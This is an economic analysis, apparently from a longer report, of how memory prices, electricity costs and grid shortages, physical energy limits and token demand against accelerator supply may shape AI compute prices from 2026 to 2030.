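Buyers will pay more for memory on average in 2027 than in 2026, even if prices rise more slowly. If prices stopped rising at the end of 2026, the 2027 average would still be 39% higher than the 2026 average, because prices were much lower early in 2026. On the path in the table, it would be 59% higher. A company that plans its 2027 spending from its average memory costs in 2026 will budget too little.

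### What expensive memory adds to an hour of accelerator time

TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. A leading accelerator has about 288 gigabytes, or 2,304 gigabits, of memory. The table spreads the cost of that memory over four years, assuming the chip is in use 80% of the time. The last column multiplies the memory cost by four, assuming the seller charges four times the chip's production cost and applies the same markup to memory.

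| Price per gigabit | Memory cost per chip | Per hour, passed on at cost | Per hour, with a fourfold markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $6,900 | $0.25 | $0.99 |
| $5.50 | $12,700 | $0.45 | $1.81 |
| $6.00 | $13,800 | $0.49 | $1.97 |

If the price of HBM doubled from $3 to $6, an hour of accelerator time that rented for $4 would cost between 25 cents and a dollar more, a rise of 6% to 25%. The effect depends on how the seller sets its prices. A seller with strong competitors might absorb part of the increase, while one with more orders than chips could charge what buyers will pay, whatever the memory costs. The calculation also leaves out interest and the ordinary DRAM in the rest of the system.

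If better software and chips otherwise lower inference prices 4.5-fold a year, even the 25% increase, as a one-time rise, would offset less than two months of that fall. The price of an accelerator-hour would have to rise 4.5-fold every year to keep inference prices level by itself.

Memory's larger effect may be to leave companies less money for other equipment. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that DRAM and flash storage would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecast that their total spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. At those rates, a company that spent $100 in 2025 would spend $93 on memory and $105 on everything else in 2026, then $202 on memory and $95 on everything else in 2027. All of the growth in 2027 would go to memory, and spending on everything else, including processors,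 buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 9%.

The 68% forecast now looks too high. It implies that these companies' memory spending will more than double in 2027, but TrendForce's November forecasts imply that the whole memory market will grow only about 56%. Both could be true only if cloud companies bought a much larger share of the world's memory. Even if memory takes a smaller share of capital spending, each dollar of that spending will buy fewer accelerators than it would at the old memory prices.

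### Why the shortage could last

Memory makers can't expand quickly, because a new factory takes years to build and equip. Micron told investors in December 2025 that its first new factory in Idaho would start producing wafers in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start production at its next large plant, in Pyeongtaek, in 2028. A wafer then takes months to become a finished product, so little of this new supply can arrive before late 2027. Existing factories have limits too. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that shortages of components, limited packaging and testing capacity, and inflexible production lines kept makers from supplying what server customers wanted.

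Some buyers expect a much worse shortage. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. Total production is unlikely to fall that far, since TrendForce expects DRAM output to grow in 2027. The figure more plausibly describes the drop in supply left for smaller buyers after makers have served the cloud companies. An earlier report, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026), cites the general manager of Team Group, which buys memory chips and sells finished modules. Such a company is affected by a shortage early, but it also benefits when its customers expect prices to rise.

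Large buyers have responded by signing long-term agreements, which give memory makers steadier income and less reason to cut prices in a weak quarter. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* therefore forecasts smaller price swings than in the past and higher long-run profit margins.

### Why a glut could follow

Memory has gone from shortage to glut many times, most recently after the booms that ended in 2018 and 2021. High prices lead every maker to expand at once, and the new factories open together a few years later. Because a factory costs a lot to build but relatively little to run, its owner keeps producing even when prices collapse. Worried buyers also order more than they need during a shortage, which makes demand look larger than it is, and later use up their stocks instead of buying.

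DRAM makers have more money to expand than ever before. TechInsights expects the three largest to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, roughly 65% more than they generated in the previous decade combined. If even a modest part of that goes into factories, supply could grow very quickly from 2028.

The first signs of weaker demand appeared in November 2026, when TrendForce said some cloud companies had begun to cut their orders for server memory and storage drives, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Other cloud companies quickly bought the DRAM that became available, so its supply stayed tight. Total demand for NAND flash, the memory in storage drives, was expected to fall while output grew. TrendForce expects flash contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling from the second quarter,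 according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

The turn in flash shows how quickly the memory market can change, since TrendForce had forecast an increase of 15–20% for the last quarter of 2026. DRAM is better protected because accelerators need HBM, which has no good substitute. But the balance between supply and demand for ordinary DRAM now depends on some cloud companies buying what others have given up. If those buyers also cut their orders, prices could fall well before the new factories open.

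The case for continued high prices is stronger for 2027, because little new supply can arrive and TrendForce, even after lowering its forecast, expects DRAM prices to be flat at worst. From 2028, a large fall is at least as likely as a lasting shortage. Buyers with long-term agreements may benefit later from a fall. 蘇 reports that some of these agreements keep prices within a set range, which held increases below the market average in late 2026. If the market price falls below that range, those buyers will pay more than the market price.

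## How electricity limits computing now and sets a floor under its price later

Electricity can raise the price of AI by becoming more expensive or by running short. Forecasters should treat the two separately. Even a doubling of the electricity price would add less than a tenth to the cost of computing, but a shortage can delay a whole data centre for years, leaving new accelerators without power and fewer available to rent.

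### What a gigawatt of electricity costs

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $0.53 billion. The consulting firm Deloitte estimates that building such a site costs $38 billion, with servers making up 60% of the total. The table spreads the server cost over five years and the rest over fifteen.

| Item | Total cost | Lifetime | Cost per year |
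|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $22.8 billion | 5 years | $4.56 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other equipment | $15.2 billion | 15 years | $1.01 billion |
| Electricity | | | $0.53 billion |
| Total | | | $6.10 billion |

Electricity makes up about 9% of the yearly cost, so doubling its price would raise that cost by about 9%. If better software and chips cut prices 4.5-fold a year, they would offset that increase in about three weeks.

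Deloitte's figures need checking, because the Epoch AI study it cites for the 60% gives that number as the servers' share of the total cost of ownership, meaning the yearly cost of owning and running the site. Two Epoch AI estimates give a firmer basis. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical building cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. Per gigawatt of total facility power, the building cost is closer to $30 billion, because cooling and other overheads leave less power for servers.

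Epoch AI's model also puts the cost of a US site with one gigawatt of NVIDIA GB200 servers at $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that electricity costs $83.40 per megawatt-hour, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to the servers' consumption, and that the site runs at 71% of capacity. On those assumptions, the site uses 7.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs $0.59 billion.

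| Basis | Other yearly costs | Electricity | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, $38 billion | $5.57 billion | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| Epoch AI, $44 billion per gigawatt of servers | $6.93 billion | $0.60 billion | 8% |
| Epoch AI, $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power | $4.73 billion | $0.53 billion | 10% |
| Epoch AI's yearly model | $7.91 billion | $0.59 billion | 7% |

The first three rows use the same lifetimes and the same $60 price. The last row has the lowest share, despite its higher electricity price, mainly because Epoch AI's model includes the return investors expect. Epoch AI also calculates that the yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven, which would put electricity's share between 5% and 8%. The share is at most about a tenth whichever build cost we choose.

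A calculation for a single chip gives a similar result. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers an H100 that sold for $30,000 and drew 700 watts. Over five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of its purchase price.

Electricity is an even smaller share of the cost for someone who rents the chip, because the rent also covers the owner's profit and idle time. If the H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, its electricity costs 8.4 cents an hour at $60 per megawatt-hour, less than 3% of a $3 hourly rent. Of the 5 cents the company pays for a checked supply contract, about 0.07 cents covers electricity. The industry insider's claim that DeepSeek's token prices were approaching the cost of electricity would be right only if DeepSeek charged about 3 cents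 per million tokens on chips like these.

Even a severe energy shock would therefore have little direct effect on AI prices. In 2026 the war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz, and the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that this raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. A 50% rise in a data centre's electricity price would raise its yearly cost by about 4% or 5%.

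### Why a shortage costs more than expensive electricity

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing hardware costs $30 billion. The hardware loses about $6 billion of its value each year, whether or not it runs, which is ten times the yearly electricity bill. Paying triple the normal price for electricity throughout the hardware's five-year life would cost an extra $6 billion, the same as the value lost during one year of waiting for a connection. The owner also loses revenue during the wait, so waiting a year is more expensive than paying the higher price.

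Builders therefore care much more about when the power arrives than about what it costs. When it arrives late, the price of an accelerator-hour rises for everyone, even for customers of data centres whose electricity bills haven't changed. Suppose the industry plans to expand capacity from 100 units to 260 in a year, but a quarter of the new capacity has to wait for power. Customers then have 220 units, 15% less than planned. They bid up the price, and the owners of working accelerators keep the increase.

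The effect on the price of a given task is weaker, because the same electricity does more work each year. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If every conventional internet search became a simple AI text query, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. But generating video, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. A power shortage therefore threatens buyers who want these newer uses more than it threatens a company that uses AI to check short contracts.

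### The outlook to 2030

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency, in its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, expects them to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies. In April, the IEA had projected 950 terawatt-hours. The November figure implies growth of about 16% a year, close to the 2025 rate, despite far higher investment.

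The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this modest growth to bottlenecks in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging, with delays measured in years. These supply limits keep the agency's central projection close to its 2025 projection, even though demand for AI has grown quickly since then.

In the April projection, electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that graphics processors double the computing they do per unit of energy every 2.7 years, a gain of 29% a year. Together, these rates would let AI computing grow about 1.6-fold a year, well below the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI recently measured.

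Chips may be improving faster than that now. AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, so if computing grew 2.6-fold over a similar period, each kilowatt-hour supported about 70% more computing. Buyers were moving to a new generation of chips at the time, so efficiency may not keep rising that fast. Even if it did, computing would grow only 2.1-fold a year under the IEA's projection of electricity use. Either computing will grow more slowly than it has, or the projection is too low.

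Forecast investment could pay for faster growth than the past trend. Investors will spend about $4 trillion on data centres by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025, and about three-quarters of the additional investment will go to sites dedicated to AI, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). At $44 billion per gigawatt, $3 trillion would pay for about 68 gigawatts of servers. At Epoch AI's rates of use and overhead, those servers would consume about 480 terawatt-hours a year, nearly all of the increase the IEA expects from all data centres. Some of the money will replace old servers instead of adding capacity, so the investment and electricity forecasts are fairly consistent.

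### Grid queues, gas turbines and local votes

A data centre can take two or three years to build, but the power lines that serve it can take much longer. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled in connection queues worldwide. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it does not measure unmet demand for AI.

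Queues also contain many projects that nobody will build. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, also gives 50 gigawatts for 93 large "AI factories" in the IEA's November outlook, so developers seem unlikely to build that much in the UK alone. Speculative applications still slow the serious ones, because grid companies have to study them all and can't easily tell which projects will be built.

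Developers in the United States have responded by planning their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA reports that satellite images show about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection has no backup when a turbine fails, and an AI server's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. The agency calculates that an off-grid site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts.

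Gas turbines are scarce too, and orders for them rose 70% in 2025. The IEA doubts that on-site generation gets large data centres running sooner, but it expects on-site gas to power around 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Most developers would still prefer to connect to the grid. Either way, they would depend heavily on gas, which should supply around 60% of the electricity for large US data centres by 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026).

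Local opposition is another source of delay. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure on 3 November 2026, citing CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. The measures restrict construction, but a developer can often build in the next county instead. The votes matter more where they rule out one of the few places with spare grid capacity.

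The IEA says data centres don't always raise their neighbours' electricity bills. In a region with spare power stations, a large, steady customer spreads the fixed costs over more sales and can lower the average price. Bills can rise where a region has to build new lines and power stations, depending on how regulators divide the cost. Developers can therefore reduce opposition by paying for the new equipment themselves.

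### Whether builders can pay their way round the shortage

The subtitle of Morales's article names power grids, not AI chips, as the real bottleneck. A chipmaker can double its output faster than a utility can plan, win approval for and build a transmission line. Developers who try to avoid the grid by generating their own power have to wait for turbines. On this view, computing can grow only as fast as new grid connections and generators become available, however much investors are willing to spend.

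The opposing case starts from how little power costs compared with the servers it runs. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates by the research firm Bernstein that generators and turbines make up about 6% of a data centre's building cost and transformers about 5%. On a $38 billion site, this equipment would cost $4.2 billion. Paying double for it would add about $280 million a year, or 5% of the site's yearly cost, so a builder should accept that price if it brings power a year earlier.

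Builders can also accept a less reliable connection. Grids often have spare capacity except during a few hours of extreme demand, so a data centre that agrees to cut its load in those hours can sometimes connect without waiting for new lines. Shutting down for 88 hours a year would reduce its annual output by 1%, whereas waiting a year to connect would use up a fifth of its servers' working life. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the queues.

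Recent construction gives the optimists some support. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. But the record comes from sites that got power, so we can learn little from it about how many others are still waiting.

Paying more for turbines does not increase the total supply until manufacturers expand, which they will do only if they expect orders to last. Until then, a company that pays to move ahead in the queue makes another company wait longer. Flexible connections use existing capacity without taking any from others. Rules on these connections may therefore do more for computing supply before 2030 than the price that builders offer for turbines.

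Limited power supply will probably delay a good deal of computing capacity in the next two or three years, then matter less as new equipment arrives. The IEA similarly considers fast growth before 2030 less likely than it did before, but thinks growth could be stronger afterwards because companies are investing to relieve the bottlenecks. A forecaster could allow for this by assuming that planned capacity arrives six to twelve months late, rather than that electricity costs more.

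### The floor under the price of computation

Over a longer period, the price of electricity matters more. If accelerators keep getting cheaper, electricity will make up a growing share of the price of computation. Eventually, that price won't be able to fall much further unless each computation uses less energy.

The GB200 rack from the Kimi K2.6 example, with its 720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, draws about 125 kilowatts, so it performs about 5.8 × 10¹² operations per joule. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a dollar buys 60 million joules:

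**operations per dollar of electricity = operations per joule × joules per dollar = 5.8 × 10¹² × 6 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰**

If the hardware and the building became free but the rack used as much energy as before, the cost of computation would fall only about twelvefold, because electricity is about 9% of the yearly cost in the first calculation. With the 7% share from Epoch AI's yearly model, it would fall fourteenfold. Halving the price of electricity would double either figure.

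The next table shows how a provider's cost for a fixed amount of computation would approach this floor if everything except electricity kept getting cheaper at the current rate for AI chips, which is 49% more performance per dollar each year. The cost starts at $1. In the last column, the energy used per operation also halves every 2.7 years.

| Years from now | Energy per operation stays the same | Energy per operation keeps falling |
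|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 5 | 21 cents | 15 cents |
| 10 | 10 cents | 2.4 cents |
| 15 | 9 cents | 0.4 cents |

If energy efficiency stopped improving, electricity would make up half the cost of computing after about six years, and the cost would nearly stop falling after ten. If efficiency kept improving at the historical rate, electricity wouldn't reach half the cost for about 16 years. Buildings and cooling equipment probably won't get cheaper as fast as chips, so actual costs would fall somewhat more slowly than either column shows.

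Competition among chipmakers could make electricity a large part of the cost of computing sooner. If a $30,000 chip cost a quarter of that to make and its maker had to sell it at cost, the buyer would pay $7,500 for the chip and $3,000 for five years of electricity. Electricity would then be 29% of the total. The buyer would save $22,500 immediately, but further cuts in the chip's price could save at most another $7,500.

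### How far energy per operation can fall

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the silicon technology in nearly all of today's processors. A processor uses energy mainly by switching transistors and by charging the wires between them:

**energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)**

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire stores per volt. The range for each quantity runs from what seems feasible with modest progress to what seems barely possible.

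| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The bottom of the first range comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is *kT* without the factor of ln 2.) Heat would cause constant errors in a transistor that used so little energy, and reliable storage takes roughly ten to a hundred times more.

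At the middle value of each range, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. To allow for the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which they convert to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations at 16 bits. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² of these per joule, so the estimated limit is about 200 times more efficient. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times.

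Voltage is one of the main reasons for the wide range, because the energy used in wires scales with the square of the voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Cutting that to 0.1 would reduce this energy 49-fold, but other researchers cited in the paper think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, which would save only about half. At low voltages, transistors leak more current and switch less reliably.

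Chips released since 2023 provide another check on the estimates. The GB200 rack performs 5.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, about 800 times below the central estimate for 4-bit operations, compared with a 200-fold gap for the H100. Ho and colleagues assumed that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation should need a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. The rack performs only about four times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the H100 performs at 16 bits, although some of the rack's energy goes to its other components. Either chip designers can still save much more energy at low precision, or the assumed saving is too large.

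If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, it would reach 200 times the H100's level around 2043, about 21 years after that chip's release in 2022. If hardware also became free, the cost of computation could fall about 2,400-fold from its present level with a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, and about 9,500-fold with an 800-fold gain. Hardware can't be free, so these are upper limits on the fall in cost. At the current 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, a 2,400-fold fall would take almost 20 years.

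Data movement could bring the limit closer, because the wire lengths in the estimate cover a processor's arithmetic units but not the path to memory. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from DRAM and 0.15 for a 16-bit operation, so fetching a single 4-bit parameter takes as much energy as about 130 operations. Serving 1,000 users with each transfer reduces this to 0.02 picojoules per user, which gives providers another reason to group requests. But each user's key-value cache is separate, so agents with long histories can't share most of the energy used to read memory.

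Ho and colleagues exclude several technologies that could move the limit further away: analogue chips, optical connections and designs that calculate inside the memory. They also exclude reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy stored in its circuits instead of releasing it as heat. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use for such a machine. But engineers would have to redesign their circuits substantially to build one, and a forecast for the next ten years shouldn't rely on it.

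If a 4-bit operation erased 30 bits, Landauer's limit would set its minimum energy at about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, two million times less than the GB200 rack uses per operation. Problems with voltage, wires and reliability will stop ordinary silicon from improving long before it reaches that minimum.

### Why the physical limits don't cap software efficiency

All these limits concern the energy used per operation, whereas a buyer pays for finished tasks:

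**electricity per task = energy per operation × operations per task × price of electricity**

Physics limits the first term, and better software reduces the second, for example by letting a smaller model do the same job. The electricity needed to check the supply contract costs 0.07 cents today. If software kept improving threefold a year, it would cost 0.008 cents in two years, even if chips didn't improve.

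If the energy used per task falls tenfold in a year, as the IEA estimates, and chips contribute a factor of 1.3, the remaining factor of 7.7 must come from smaller models, better software and fuller use of each chip. That is well above Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a threefold gain from software, perhaps because the IEA's figure reflects tasks that had only recently become possible. With either figure, chips account for the smaller part of the saving.

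Software efficiency must also have a limit, because any program needs some computation to check a contract. But nobody knows the minimum number of operations needed, and it can't be derived from Landauer's principle. A forecaster can therefore estimate a minimum price for an operation on silicon, but not for checking a contract.

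## Whether demand will outrun supply and raise the price of accelerator time

A shortage of accelerators could raise AI prices long before they fall to any physical floor. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It concluded that a shortage was probably close and that tokens from large models would become more expensive. Accelerator rents have since risen, as we would expect in a shortage, but the average price businesses pay for tokens has fallen.

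### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In a newer, lower estimate from October 2026, it reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023.

Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the 3.3-fold trend, which seems to describe chips already installed, comes from quarterly sales, as the other figure does. The two differ mainly because they cover different periods. The higher one includes the boom of 2023, so the lower one is a better guide to 2027.

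When sales growth slows, growth in total capacity slows more gradually. Suppose capacity reaches 100 units after growing 3.3-fold in a year, so that about 70 units are new. If sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, they add 175 units in the next year and total capacity grows 2.75-fold. In the year after that, it grows 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's recent measurement of 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity fits this pattern.

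Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes data on chips that makers have sold or delivered, rated by their peak speed in 8-bit operations. The total therefore includes chips still waiting for electricity and misses gains from faster memory and better software. It also doesn't separate chips that serve customers from chips that developers keep for research.

Growth in sales could pick up again. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. NVIDIA had not reported any sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's partner in making them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

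### How fast demand is growing

Epoch AI based its tenfold figure on token counts. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and the research publication Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both counts had grown about tenfold in a year.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens would be needed if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as people at the largest technology companies do. There are about 30 million programmers, and 47% of those surveyed in 2025 used AI every day, which suggests around 14 million daily users. Meta's employees averaged roughly 1 million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly allowed some engineers to spend $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, 14 million programmers would use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The top of that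 range is implausible as a forecast of paid demand, because 14 million programmers spending $300 every working day would spend more than $1 trillion a year.

Growth rates alone can't tell us when a shortage will begin. We also need to know how far apart demand and capacity are today:

**years until demand reaches capacity = log(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log(demand growth ÷ capacity growth)**

If each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a ninth of the world's 5 billion tokens a second, or 0.56 billion, are output. Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips alone could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with requests of that length. The middle column of the table assumes that all of this capacity serves customers with a model like Kimi. The last column assumes that 60% of it goes to research and that the average model needs four times as much computing as Kimi, which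 leaves customers a tenth of the 20 billion tokens. Every row assumes that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in tokens | All capacity available | A tenth available |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 6.7-fold | 5.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 4.6-fold | 12 years | 4.2 years |

The two lower growth rates come from Dubach, who found that the number of tokens Google processed across all its products grew 6.7-fold between May 2025 and May 2026. The monthly total for May 2026 equals the 1.2 billion tokens a second that Epoch AI used, so "about tenfold" overstated Google's growth. The number of tokens that other companies buy through Google's programming interfaces grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

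### Why a token count is a poor measure of computing

A token from a small model counts the same as one from a large model, though it takes less computation. Tencent's cheap Hy4 Flash model uses 12 billion parameters for each token, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), while Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion. If Kimi customers doubled their token use and got all the extra tokens from Hy4 Flash, the computation for those parameters would rise by only about 38%.

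Agents make the problem worse because they resend so much text. OpenRouter gives developers access to many providers' models, and its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents accounted for 19% of the company's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. By October 2026, the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from people, and 99% of agents' tokens were input. Much of that input comes from a cache, and an uncached input token costs customers almost eight times as much on average.

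Cheap models also process most of the tokens. In late November, open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the money. On average, a token from a closed model therefore cost about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. The number of tokens on OpenRouter grew 25-fold in a year, but demand for accelerators almost certainly grew much less.

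### What scarcity looked like in 2026

AI companies rationed use before they raised prices. Anthropic tightened its limits at peak hours and offered customers incentives to work at quieter times. Even companies with large supplies of their own sought more. Epoch AI reports that Google, which designs its own accelerators, has rented capacity from SpaceX, as Anthropic has.

Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that rents also rose, by 48% over the past year at neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. CoreWeave, one of the largest, charged 30% to 50% more when customers renewed their leases. In the table of recent prices, the monthly changes come from EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), and the late-November prices from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as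 B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Accelerator | Rent per hour | Date | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 in transactions, $3.53 advertised | Mid-October 2026 | Up 6.7% in November |
| B200 | $9.52, implied | 28 November 2026 | Up 10.9% in November |
| B300 | $10.85, implied | 28 November 2026 | Down 5.7% in a week |

The B200 and B300 figures are implied prices, which may differ from what customers pay in completed rentals, so they aren't directly comparable with the H100's transaction price. If a provider paid $9.52 an hour for a Blackwell chip instead of the $4 assumed in the Kimi example, a million output tokens with short inputs would cost it about 45 cents instead of 19.

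Amazon's chief executive also said in July that the company would spend $220 billion in 2026 and still lack the capacity to meet demand, according to Tunguz. Sellers have good reason to tell investors this, so the rents are stronger evidence of a shortage. At the top of the market, Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, according to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*. But a better model can command a higher price even when computing is plentiful.

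### Average token prices fell anyway

Ramp, which manages business spending, calculates that its customers paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from $1.15 in March (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the drop partly to price cuts and partly to customers moving to cheaper models. The share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September.

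Such a move lowers the average even if every price list stays the same. If advanced models cost $1.20 per million tokens and others cost 40 cents, that change in shares alone cuts the average by 8%. So Ramp's figure doesn't refute the forecast by Epoch AI, which expected tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models in a shortage. But Ramp's customers also paid the leading providers less per token. Between 1 August and early September, the average price fell 38% for OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% for Anthropic, to 90 cents.

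The gap between growth in use and growth in spending is even wider in the November figures. EconoTimes reported that paid token use rose 79% from October while the average price fell 39%. Spending rose 8%, after rising 40% the month before. The article doesn't name its data source. The numbers may come from OpenRouter, because a follow-up article presents OpenRouter's figures as an extension of the same reporting, but they could also describe a different group of customers.

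### How much more people use when prices fall

Many investors expect cheaper tokens to increase total spending. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although token prices had fallen more than 90% since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox. The British economist William Stanley Jevons argued in the 19th century that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it.

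Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price:

**elasticity = log(new use ÷ old use) ÷ log(old price ÷ new price)**

A price cut raises spending if the elasticity is above 1, lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if the elasticity is exactly 1. For November the formula gives log(1.79) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.61), or about 1.2. Dividing 79% by 39% gives 2, which is misleading for changes this large. With an elasticity of 2, a 39% price cut would have raised spending by 64%.

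OpenRouter's figures show that the response weakened during the year. The last row of the table compares the four weeks ending in mid-November with the four weeks before.

| Period in 2026 | Growth in use | Growth in spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, early January to late November | 52-fold | 8.4-fold | 2.2 |
| EconoTimes, October to November | 1.79-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.2 |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks | 1.39-fold | None | 1.0 |

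OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. It is approaching 1, although *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes it as falling ever closer to zero. At zero, people would not increase their token use after a price cut, but OpenRouter's customers increased theirs by 39% in four weeks.

One month of data can't settle the question, because a shift toward cheaper models can produce the same numbers without any price cut. Suppose customers buy 100 units of tokens at $1 each in October. In November they buy the same 100 units, plus 79 units from a new model at 10 cents each. Use rises 79%, spending rises 8% and the average price falls 40%, although no model's price has changed. EconoTimes reported higher use of two cheap Chinese models that month.

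Use also grows for reasons other than price, such as better models and new kinds of agents. If token use would have risen 20% in November at unchanged prices, the price cut explains only the remaining 49% increase, and the elasticity is about 0.8. Tunguz estimates a much higher elasticity of 4.3 for Ramp's customers, but he attributes all growth to cheaper tokens and assumes that prices fell 43%. The growth he reports, 11.1-fold in use and 4.7-fold in spending, implies that prices fell 58% and that the elasticity is 2.8.

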